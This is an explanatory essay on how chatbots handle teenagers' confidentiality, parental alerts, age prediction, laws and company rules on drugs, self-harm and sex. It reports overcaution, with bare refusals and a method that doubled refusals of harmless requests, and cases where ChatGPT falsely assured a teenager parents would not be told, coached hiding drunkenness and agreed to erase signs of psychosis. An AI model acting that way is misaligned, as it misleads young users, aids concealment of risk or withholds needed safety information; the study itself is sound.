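A chatbot company could offer teenagers a form of conditional confidentiality, and OpenAI and Meta already offer parts of it. Parents can't read the conversations, but the company may warn them if a teenager seems to be at serious risk. In tests of ChatGPT, though, many explicit statements about suicide led to no warning. A company that stores what teenagers write can't honestly promise them complete secrecy.

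### How a chatbot differs from a doctor

In the United States, the 16-year-old's conversation with a doctor about ecstasy and cocaine would differ from the same conversation with a chatbot in at least seven ways.

| | Doctor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and age | Normally knows both | Has the age given at sign-up, and perhaps a prediction |
| Training and licence | Can lose a licence for betraying a patient | Has no licence to lose |
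| Legal privilege | Often applies, with exceptions | Doesn't apply |
| Records | Health privacy law covers them | The company's own policy and general privacy law cover them |
| Judging danger | Can see and examine the patient | Mostly has only what the user types |
| Follow-up | Can phone or arrange another visit | Usually waits for the user to write again |
| Duty to report child abuse | Yes, in every state | Generally none, though companies must report sexual abuse images they find |

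Legal privilege is the right to keep certain private conversations out of court. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that conversations with ChatGPT don't have this protection and argued that they should. Two months earlier, a judge had ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as evidence in a copyright case. The company had to keep saving new conversations until September.

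Few teenagers' questions will interest a court, but a company can also fail or be sold. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the commentator Brinsa, reports that a company formed that November has bid $10 million for the app, its AI models and everything users have written in their chats. The deal depends on a court order that would let the chats be transferred without asking users again. When a medical practice closes, its records also go to someone else, but health privacy law generally still covers them.

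### What triggers an alert, and what parents see

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. It said at the time that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. A month later, OpenAI added in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that teenagers have their own privacy rights and that parents can link accounts only with the teenager's permission.

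Once a parent and teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, software looks for signs of danger and trained staff review what it flags. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI promised to contact parents by email, text message and phone notification if the reviewers saw signs of acute distress. The current rules, set out in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, also cover eating disorders and violence. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

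In July 2026, Meta added alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says the alerts were live in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and that other countries would follow by the end of the year.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can trigger an alert | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or the closure of an account over violence | A reference to suicide or self-harm, even a subtle one |
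| Who reviews it | Trained staff, though violence may follow a different process | A person checks every chat the software flags |
| What the alert gives parents | The type of concern, and sometimes sources of support, but no conversation | A warning and advice on how to talk to the teenager |

Meta also shows supervising parents up to ten topics that their teenager has asked about in the past week. The 16-year-old's question about ecstasy would probably appear as "Health and Well-being", which covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents see all of these subtopics regardless of which one the teenager asked about, so they can't tell a question about ecstasy from one about a sprained ankle. Teenagers can see the same topics, and Meta suggests that families look at them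 together.

Other services have told parents about their children's use of a chatbot rather than about signs of danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025. The company's weekly email told parents how long a teenager had spent in the app and with which characters, but not what they had written. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, it notified parents the first time their child used it and let them turn off access through Family Link, Google's parental control service.

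Neither OpenAI nor Meta lists an accidental overdose as a reason to alert a parent. A doctor who learned that a 16-year-old had taken a dangerous combination of drugs would act to save their life, whether or not the teenager had meant to hurt themselves. The companies could add an overdose in progress to their reasons for alerting a parent and still keep ordinary questions about drugs private. The chatbot would still have to tell the teenager to call an ambulance first, because a parent might not see the alert in time.

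### How well do the alerts work?

Neither company seems to have published how many dangerous conversations its alerts miss or how many alerts are false alarms. The best evidence on missed conversations comes from two tests of ChatGPT in autumn 2026.

For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts. They posed as four fictional teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

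Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did slightly better. Before OpenAI launched its new teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026, testers sent 990 messages on one account. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first such message. On another account after the launch, 251 of 450 messages warranted a crisis resource, and two alerts arrived, each within an hour.

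Mentioning a hotline is a much smaller step than contacting a parent, and one alert can cover a whole run of messages, so these figures don't mean that ChatGPT missed 249 of 251 emergencies. The new accounts are stronger evidence of a problem, because a parent would want to know that their child had asked for help planning suicide.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. OpenAI told the testers that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. It announced in January 2026 that it was working with OpenAI on a youth safety measure,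 so it isn't a habitual opponent of the company.

The second test casts doubt on the idea that an account needs weeks of history. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (now the Center for Countering Digital Harm) linked four pairs of parent and teenage accounts and waited at least a day. It then asked ChatGPT 30 questions from each teenage account, which gave the user's age as 13. According to Brinsa, the British and Irish parent accounts received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no alerts in at least five days of checking. None of the four received an alert about eating disorders.

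An alert can therefore arrive quickly on a new account, but four pairs are too few to show why two parents heard nothing. The software may have missed the danger, or reviewers may have seen the conversations and decided against an alert. Common Sense Media has tested faster systems, including mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

False alarms are harder to study from outside, but they are almost inevitable because serious danger is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations involved a teenager in serious danger, software that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 1,089 conversations. Only about one in 12 of those would be a real emergency. Human review can stop most of the false alarms from reaching parents, but strangers would then read about 1,000 private conversations with teenagers who were in no serious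 danger.

### Age prediction

A doctor can usually find a patient's date of birth in the medical record. ChatGPT relies on what users enter when they sign up and, since January 2026, on software that predicts their age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Its predictions draw on the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the software estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says the company will also use teenage settings when it isn't confident about someone's age.

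Common Sense Media's testers couldn't get ChatGPT to switch their accounts to its teenage version. They registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 messages about subjects such as puberty, homework and summer camp. They also said they were 13 and in middle school, which ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies. The software may need more than a week of use, but it is supposed to choose the safer setting when a user's age is in doubt, and by then there was good reason to doubt that these users were adults.

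TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT has also wrongly placed some adults under teenage restrictions. They can prove their age by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, but some see that as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfies and documents within seven days. It also says that the predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

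Parents can get alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's. If a teenager signs up alone and ChatGPT correctly predicts their age, it applies the teenage restrictions but doesn't alert a parent. The alerts would not have helped Sam Nelson, who was 18 when his logged questions about drugs began. Adults can choose a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify, but only about concerns involving suicide.

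### Laws on access to teenagers' chats

Few American laws deal directly with parents' access to what a teenager tells a chatbot. A federal children's privacy law lets parents review the personal information that online services collect from their child, but only until the child turns 13. State laws on medical records don't cover these conversations either, because a general chatbot isn't a health care provider.

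In 2025 California passed SB 243, one of the first laws on chatbots and minors. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, it requires a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human, and to detect and redirect suicidal thoughts. The law took effect in January 2026 and doesn't require companies to tell parents. A newer Californian law, which Common Sense Media mentions, will require companies to turn off personalised advertising settings for teenagers, who won't be able to turn them back on by themselves, even if they unlink from a parent.

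A federal bill would give parents much more access. Senator Jon Husted introduced the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would require companies that offer companion chatbots to get a parent's consent before a minor could use them, and to tell that parent immediately about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. Teenagers couldn't opt out by unlinking their account from a parent's, as they can with OpenAI's alerts. The bill would protect some teenagers whose accounts aren't currently linked to a parent's, but others might avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts or move to a service that ignored the law.

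### Which clinical rules could a chatbot follow?

Doctors who follow good practice explain the limits of confidentiality before they ask about anything sensitive. Software could do this more consistently than people, since it can show the same notice every time. For a linked account, the notice might read, "Your parents can't read this chat. If you seem to be in serious danger, trained staff may read it and warn them. The company also keeps a record of what you write."

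Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT saying that it was nonjudgemental and wouldn't contact parents, even though the account was registered to a 16-year-old and had a linked parent and alerts turned on. The statement may be true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would reasonably take it as a promise that their parents wouldn't be told. If OpenAI then alerted a parent, the teenager would probably feel betrayed, like the Viennese patients who told their therapists less after a breach of confidentiality.

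An honest notice could also put some teenagers off. In the Californian trial with recorded doctors, students seemed more willing to return after a conditional promise than after no promise, but nobody has tested this with chatbots. A notice at sign-up is easy to forget, so the chatbot should repeat it when the conversation turns to something that could lead to an alert.

The rule about breaking confidentiality only for serious danger transfers less well to chatbots. A doctor who hears an ambiguous remark can ask what the patient meant. Meta says it will alert the parent if a teenager's intent is unclear, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms for the same reason. More questions would help reviewers tell a dark joke from a plan, but ChatGPT now asks very few. Almost all its replies to Common Sense Media's crisis messages included a question before the August launch, compared with only 13% afterwards.

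Neither company's published description of its alerts mentions telling the teenager first. A doctor might say, "I have to ring your mum. What would you like me to tell her?" That gives the teenager some control and a chance to say that home isn't safe. A chatbot could ask the same question as soon as the software flagged a conversation, and the reviewer could read the answer before deciding whether to alert a parent. But a suicidal teenager might unlink the accounts to stop the alert, or attempt suicide before anyone could help. OpenAI could reduce the first risk by preventing teenagers from unlinking their accounts during a review.

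The easiest thing for a chatbot to do is encourage a teenager to talk to a trusted adult. On messages that called for a crisis resource, the share of ChatGPT's replies that did so rose from 87% before the launch to 94% afterwards. Nobody knows how many teenagers would follow the advice. A doctor can offer to be present when the teenager talks to a parent, but a chatbot can only help the teenager plan what to say.

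A chatbot company can't promise teenagers complete secrecy. A court order or a sale could expose their conversations, and OpenAI uses them to train its models unless the teenager or a linked parent turns that setting off. A company could come closer to a doctor's promise by turning training off for every minor, deleting sensitive chats quickly and limiting which staff can read them. But any service that sends alerts has to keep some record long enough for reviewers to check it.

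### When a teenager asks a chatbot to keep a secret

OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, published in December 2025, tell ChatGPT to take extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". According to Common Sense Media, the rules also say ChatGPT shouldn't help a minor hide symptoms or messages from a trusted caregiver.

Refusing to help a teenager hide something is stricter than keeping quiet about it, but it isn't the same as telling a parent. A doctor may not tell a mother that her son got drunk, but wouldn't coach him on how to hide it from her. In the *Fake Friend* test, ChatGPT advised Brad, an invented 13-year-old, on concealing drunkenness at school. It did better in the 2026 tests, where it refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother.

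ChatGPT was less careful when a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget everything and tell no one. It replied that it had removed the details from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. A doctor wouldn't erase a patient's notes on request. Erasing the memory could make the next conversation more dangerous, because ChatGPT would no longer have a record of the voices.

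Caution about secrets could do harm if it led a chatbot to refuse to help. A teenager who writes "I can't tell my mum" about a badly infected piercing still needs to know that the infection requires medical care. The chatbot can explain that, ask why she feels she can't tell her mother, and help her think of another adult to tell.

### Worried parents and unsafe homes

Parents have a strong case for alerts because, unlike a chatbot, they can knock on the bedroom door, lock away medicines, drive to a hospital or sit with a child all night. Brinsa points out that an ordinary afternoon and one in which a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice "can look exactly alike from the kitchen". OpenAI makes a similar argument for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, saying parents often can't see how AI systems interact with their children.

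That is a reason to tell parents about danger, but not to let them read everything. A teenager who expected a parent to read each question would probably stop asking the embarrassing ones, so the parent would learn nothing from the chats anyway. A short alert also keeps some things private. Parents may learn that their son has talked about self-harm without learning that he was upset about a boyfriend they didn't know he had.

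Even a short alert is dangerous for some teenagers. Common Sense Media's test used invented teenagers, including Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. In one message, the testers warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. No alert went out, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the warning and withheld the alert.

A doctor in that position could call a child protection agency instead of the father. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact the emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Altman has said telling the authorities in such cases "may be reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*. That rule wouldn't cover Amara's case, because her father would be easy to reach.

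A teenager like Amara could refuse to link accounts, or unlink them later. But an abusive parent might insist on the link, and would get a message if she removed it. ChatGPT also lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, as it already lets adults choose a trusted contact. Reviewers could then alert that person if the conversation suggested that the parent was the danger. OpenAI would need to check that the person named was an adult, since a 14-year-old might name a friend who would keep quiet.

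## What do AI companies' rules for teenagers say, and how should a chatbot answer?

AI companies' published rules list the subjects that need extra care with teenagers, but they seldom specify which facts a chatbot should still provide. OpenAI's rules allow safety information about drugs, while Google and Meta have described keeping some subjects away from teenagers altogether. California's law on chatbots and minors mainly covers suicide and sexual content. Doctors have a clearer rule, which is to counsel patients about a drug's risks but not help them get it.

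### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. These commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging them to seek support offline, being clear about what to expect, and treating them neither condescendingly nor as adults.

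OpenAI tells its model to take extra care "when discussing" six subjects with teenagers, including "dangerous activities and substances" and "body image and disordered eating". This wording implies that the model may discuss them. In riskier conversations, teenagers should get stronger safeguards, safer alternatives and encouragement to find help offline. If the danger is imminent, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services.

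Under these principles, a 16-year-old who asked about ecstasy and cocaine could therefore get a warning. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention dangerous combinations or the signs of an overdose, so a reply that only advised against both drugs and suggested talking to a trusted adult would seem to comply as well.

Other OpenAI documents set different limits. The company's usage policies ban the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and dangerous challenges for minors. That ban mainly stops a chatbot from facilitating these activities. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares its adult and teenage settings, promises broader protection against "exposure to or promotion of harmful topics". A ban on exposure could also block warnings, because explaining why two drugs are dangerous together requires mentioning drugs.

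Fox News reports that the rules for teenagers put protection ahead of the user's autonomy when safety is at risk, and that they also apply to requests framed as fiction, history or education. Otherwise, a teenager could get help planning a night of drug use by asking for it as a short story. But if ChatGPT applied the rule too broadly, it might also refuse to help a pupil write a health report on alcohol poisoning.

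The rule against helping teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers shouldn't stop ChatGPT from explaining that a clinic offers confidential contraception, even though the teenager's parents might never find out about the visit.

OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the chatbot handles risky viral challenges, extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, though OpenAI can't guarantee that every reply will be appropriate. The Associated Press headlined its story *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), but OpenAI describes the restriction more narrowly, as safeguards on "explicit sexual or graphic content". The difference matters because a chatbot that never talked about sex might refuse to answer a girl who asks about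 a missed contraceptive pill.

With the launch, OpenAI began publishing results from tests against its teenage standards. The tests cover areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods, and OpenAI describes the cases as challenging. To find out whether the safeguards also block useful warnings, OpenAI would need to include questions the model should answer and count refusals as failures.

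### Rules for other developers

OpenAI has also tried to influence the rest of the industry. Its Teen Safety Blueprint calls for protections across all AI companies, and in March 2026 it released a set of policies that other developers can use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
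- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Neither drugs nor self-harm has a policy of its own, although questions about alcohol could fall under the policy on age-restricted goods. The policies are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model that judges whether a piece of text breaks a written policy. The developer then decides how to handle text that breaks a policy, and could replace it with a bare refusal or have the chatbot try again and keep the safety information.

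OpenAI calls these policies a starting point and recommends combining them with other safeguards, including age-appropriate replies. It also warns that poorly defined policies can lead to "overly broad filtering". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, says they set a "meaningful safety floor". The policies can help a small developer detect a starvation diet before a teenager reads it, but they don't supply the advice that should replace it.

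### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. Other organisations can build services for minors with its models, but Anthropic cautions in its guidelines that its safeguards aren't infallible and that these organisations should add their own.

An age limit makes a company's rules simpler, but some teenagers will sign up anyway. A 16-year-old who claims to be 18 gets answers meant for adults. Anthropic has said that it disables accounts when it confirms they belong to minors, which also gives the teenager a reason to avoid mentioning school, parents or anything else that would help the chatbot give suitable advice.

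Google opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023. It said it had added guardrails to help keep unsafe content, such as material about illegal or age-restricted substances, out of replies to them. A warning about ecstasy and cocaine could still appear if the guardrails blocked only unsafe content, but not if they blocked all discussion of these substances.

In August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. This kind of refusal is easier to defend for these subjects than for drugs, because details about self-injury or dieting can themselves do harm. But a teenager who has fainted after days without food also needs to know to get urgent medical care.

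Two months later, Meta said that its AI's replies to teenagers would follow the standard for films rated PG-13, an American rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. A film rating is a poor guide to health advice because it classifies what a film shows, not whether it is safe to copy. A PG-13 film could show friends leaving an unconscious boy to sleep off his drinking, but a chatbot should advise against doing that.

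### What the law requires of an answer

California's SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol to stop their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, according to *SB 1119*, the California Assembly's analysis of a later bill. The law also restricts sexually explicit material for minors. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243* adds that chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and that some injured users can sue. These provisions don't specify how a chatbot should answer a question about mixing drugs.

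California added to these rules in September 2026 with *SB 1119*, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. The law covers everyone under 18 and provides for independent child safety audits. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The written assessment must summarise any tests for each harm the law covers.

An earlier version of the bill, from April 2026, would have regulated answers more directly. It would have required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging children to take narcotics, drink alcohol or engage in disordered eating, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The same list included "providing health advice", which, taken literally, would have stopped a chatbot from telling a teenager how to look after an unconscious friend.

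O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, says the later bill's main requirements include protecting young people from self-harm content, sexually exploitative content and "other high-risk interactions", and connecting them with crisis support. Her list doesn't include a ban on health advice. O'Leary is OpenAI's vice president for global policy, and the company wanted the governor to sign the bill. Some business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it, calling its duties burdensome and overly prescriptive.

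A stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), had failed the year before. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. Any law that penalises companies for harmful answers but not for leaving out warnings gives them a similar incentive to refuse.

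Legislators elsewhere have considered bills with different aims. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that promotes its own model bill, tracks state proposals in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* and classifies them by whether they address manipulative features, extreme harms or data privacy. An Arizona bill on extreme harms passed both houses in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

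Companies could also face lawsuits under ordinary product liability law. In a case against Character Technologies, a court declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim go ahead. Courts may therefore ask whether a chatbot gave unsafe guidance that people could foreseeably rely on, according to the Petrie-Flom Center commentary. It is much harder to predict how a court would treat a refusal, because a family would have to show that a warning would have changed what happened.

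### The clinical standard

In their April 2026 commentary, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon argue that chatbots should follow the standard American doctors already use. Doctors risk prosecution and the loss of their licence if they prescribe drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted federal category, but no federal law stops them from advising patients who take those drugs. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends education about safer drug use, and courts have held that doctors must warn patients about dangerous interactions, even with illegal drugs.

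Etkin and Joralemon propose four rules:

1. Chatbots should provide accurate harm reduction information, for example about interactions between drugs.
2. They should distinguish questions that seek safety from questions that seek facilitation.
3. They should refer people to addiction specialists and harm reduction services.
4. Companies should look for risks in combined data instead of tracking individual users.

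Their example of safety information is how to test a drug for fentanyl, and their example of facilitation is how to make methamphetamine. Most teenagers' questions fall between the two. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary notes that advice on how much psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) to take could support legal therapy in Oregon but a federal crime in Idaho, so it has no single rule for doses, which Sam Nelson asked about in his first logged question.

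That question also shows a problem with the second rule, because it was a request for both safety information and help with the risky activity. A chatbot that had to choose one label for the question would either withhold the warning or provide the dose. It could avoid this by labeling each piece of information it might include in its reply, rather than the question as a whole.

The proposal covers patients in general and has no specific guidance on minors. A doctor would usually also advise a 16-year-old to abstain and encourage them to involve a parent, as Heward and colleagues recommend. The fourth rule would also need an exception for minors, because parental alerts work only if a company monitors individual accounts.

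### Rewriting unsafe replies and refusals

Researchers at Virginia Tech have built a system that corrects a chatbot's refusals to teenagers as well as its unsafe replies. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CR4T*, short for Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers. One program assigns the teenager's question to one of five areas, such as substance use. A chatbot drafts a reply, and other software checks whether the draft is unsafe or a refusal. If it is either, a language model rewrites it under the rules for that area. Otherwise, the teenager sees the draft unchanged.

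For substance use, the rules have a rewriter remove any help with getting, using or intensifying the effects of a drug, including doses and ways to hide it. The rewriter then adds non-judgemental health information, healthier ways to cope and encouragement to seek support. This is close to the distinction between facilitation and safety information, but "using" is ambiguous, so a rewriter could delete advice never to take a drug alone because it is technically guidance on using it.

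An and colleagues tested the system on 513 questions with four fairly small models, which produced 2,052 replies.

| | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 | 239 |
| Rewriting every reply | 15 | 187 |
| Rewriting only unsafe replies and refusals | 8 | 77 |

Refusals were far more common than unsafe replies, and selective rewriting reduced both. Rewriting every reply made two of the models refuse more often, perhaps because sensitive questions also triggered refusals of the rewriting task. The system repaired 96% of the faulty replies from one model but only 34% from another. It repaired 37 of the 58 faulty replies about substance use.

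A reply counted as repaired as long as the checking software classed the new version as safe and not a refusal. Two AI judges also rated the rewritten replies as more informative, on average 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5 before, but the judges agreed with each other only moderately. No teenagers took part. The system also counts every refusal as a fault, which makes more sense when a pupil asks about alcohol poisoning than when someone asks how to find a dealer.

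### Supportive refusals

Another team kept the refusal but tried to make it kinder and more useful. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, give each refusal four parts:

1. a warm acknowledgement and a clear refusal
2. a short self-help step
3. a referral to a relevant service
4. a hopeful closing sentence

For drugs and alcohol, the self-help step draws on motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people express their own reasons to change. The team wrote 14 example replies and matched them to 8,019 risky requests, about a quarter of which were about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. They then tried teaching the approach to the same AI model either through a long instruction given before each conversation or through further training on the examples.

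Another AI model scored the replies to 500 requests. The instruction raised the average score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of replies with a referral from 64.8% to 95.2%. After extra training, the model refused and gave a referral almost every time, but its replies became less relevant. It treated some harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook victims, witnesses or people facing an emergency for people who wanted to hurt someone.

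The instruction also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a separate test that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that sounded similar, the model refused 78.5% of the harmful ones, up from 63.0%, and 24.0% of the harmless ones, up from 12.4%. A teenager asking an innocent question about drugs could therefore be more likely to get a sympathetic refusal.

Barmina and colleagues rated replies on refusal, use of psychological methods, referrals and relevance, but not on whether they included the facts someone needed to stay safe, which matter most for harm reduction. A warm refusal with a helpline number could score very well without mentioning that ecstasy and cocaine are dangerous together. They didn't design the system for minors or test it on real users, and they caution that better scores don't show that anyone would be safer.

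The two systems could complement each other. *PSYCHOSAFE* offers a respectful way to decline a request for a stronger high, and *CR4T* has a rule for adding health information. A combined version would still need a clinician to decide which facts to include in each reply.

### What brief counselling can achieve

The evidence for motivational interviewing is stronger when people deliver it than when chatbots do. In 2015 Emily Tanner-Smith and Mark Lipsey combined results from 185 groups of adolescents and young adults in studies of brief alcohol counselling. In a typical programme, someone talks with a young person about their drinking over one or a few sessions, compares it with what others their age drink and helps them set a goal.

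Adolescents who received counselling drank less than those who didn't (effect size 0.27) and had fewer alcohol-related problems (0.19). An effect of 0.27 means the average counselled teenager drank less than about 61% of the comparison group. This effect is modest, but more than four times D.A.R.E.'s average effect on drug use. The benefits lasted up to a year, and longer programmes did no better than shorter ones.

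In a related analysis that year, Tanner-Smith and colleagues found that counselling about alcohol alone didn't reduce the use of other drugs, but programmes that covered alcohol and other drugs reduced the use of both. So if a chatbot talks to a teenager only about drinking, we probably shouldn't expect the conversation to reduce their use of pills as well.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In an English trial of 443 pupils aged 14 and 15 who drank riskily, a counselling session at school didn't reduce their drinking a year later. Another English trial recruited teenagers in emergency departments and gave some of them brief advice in person and others an app. Neither group drank less than teenagers who had only answered questions about alcohol. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on prevention, found too little evidence in 2018 to recommend for or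 against such counselling in primary care for 12- to 17-year-olds.

Supportive questions about a teenager's drinking are therefore worth including in a reply, but a company shouldn't assume they will change behaviour. The app trial is the most relevant to chatbots because it tested software, though an app with fixed content is very different from a conversation.

### Four questions

The table applies three of the replies described at the start to four questions. The examples are outlines, and a real reply would depend on what the teenager had already said.

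| Question | Bare refusal | Discouragement with safety information | Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My friend drank loads and won't wake up." | Can't discuss underage drinking | Call an ambulance now, turn them on their side, stay with them and watch their breathing | Ways to keep the night secret from their parents |
| "I missed my pill yesterday. What do I do?" | Can't discuss sex with under-18s | Which pill is it, how late are you, and have you had sex? The leaflet or a pharmacist can tell you what to do next | Hardly applies, since the pill prevents harm |
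| "I bought this muscle drug online. How do I take it?" | Can't discuss performance-enhancing drugs | Don't take it. The label may be wrong. Show it to a doctor, and get urgent help for chest pain or yellow skin | A schedule of doses, or a better supplier |
| "How do I get a stronger high?" | Can't discuss illegal drugs | No help with that. Taking more or adding another drug can kill. Have you taken anything tonight? | A larger dose or another drug to add |

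When a teenager says a friend won't wake up, a bare refusal is the worst reply because the friend could stop breathing or choke on vomit. The chatbot should first tell the teenager to call emergency services and not to leave the friend to sleep it off. If the teenager is afraid of getting into trouble, the chatbot can tell them to call anyway. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary mentions Good Samaritan laws, which give some legal protection to people who seek help during an overdose, but the chatbot shouldn't wait to work out which law applies before telling the teenager to call.

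**The missed pill.** The right answer depends on the kind of pill, because some allow a much longer delay than others. The chatbot has to ask which kind the girl takes, or explain the rules for each. It should also mention condoms and emergency contraception, in case she has had sex or expects to. Advice to abstain would add little and might be insulting, since some girls take the pill for acne or painful periods and aren't having sex. The girl already has the pill, so refusing to explain it would mainly make pregnancy more likely, though someone who thinks contraception encourages sex might still call the answer facilitation.

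The teenager with the muscle drug is asking for a dosing plan, which the chatbot should decline to give. It can admit that some of these drugs build muscle, then should ask whether he has taken any. If he has, he should tell a doctor exactly what he took and for how long, and bring the packaging, because the doctor may want to order blood tests. If he hasn't, the packet in his drawer is still a better reason to see a doctor than a general warning about steroids.

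Asking how to get a stronger high is the clearest request for facilitation, and under every rule described here, the chatbot would decline it. The rules differ on what it should say next. A useful reply briefly warns the teenager about the drug they named, without listing every dangerous combination, and asks whether they have already taken it. If they say the usual amount no longer works, the chatbot can explain that this may be a sign of growing dependence and encourage them to talk to a doctor.

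The next table shows what each approach would probably lead to. These are applications of published rules, not test results.

| | Friend won't wake | Missed pill | Muscle drug | Stronger high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Under-18 Principles | Urge emergency help | Probably answer, since the sexual limits concern explicit content and roleplay | Take extra care and encourage offline support | The same, with no drug warning clearly required |
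| Etkin and Joralemon's clinical standard | Urge emergency help | Answer as a clinician would | Warn and refer, but the rule on doses is unclear | Decline, warn and refer |
| CR4T | Give health information | Answer, unless the draft is a refusal that it fails to repair | Remove doses, keep health information | Remove doses, keep health information |
| PsychoSafe | Refer to help, with some risk of misreading the emergency | Answer normally, since contraception is outside its five areas | Probably decline kindly and refer | Decline kindly and refer, with no drug warning required |

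None of these approaches clearly requires everything in the recommended replies. The clinical standard comes closest to requiring the warnings, and CR4T is clearest about withholding doses. A company could combine them in a rule that its staff could check. Under that rule, the chatbot would leave out anything that helps a teenager get a drug, plan its use or strengthen its effect, and would include the dangers and emergency signs for the drug the teenager named.

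### At 13, at 17 and when age is unknown

OpenAI has one set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, encourages developers "to take a more protective approach for younger users", according to OpenAI. One set of rules can allow for this if the chatbot explains things differently to younger teenagers and involves adults more strongly, while still giving the safety information.

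The advice about the unconscious friend shouldn't depend on the user's age. If an adult is nearby, the chatbot can tell the teenager to shout for them while calling an ambulance.

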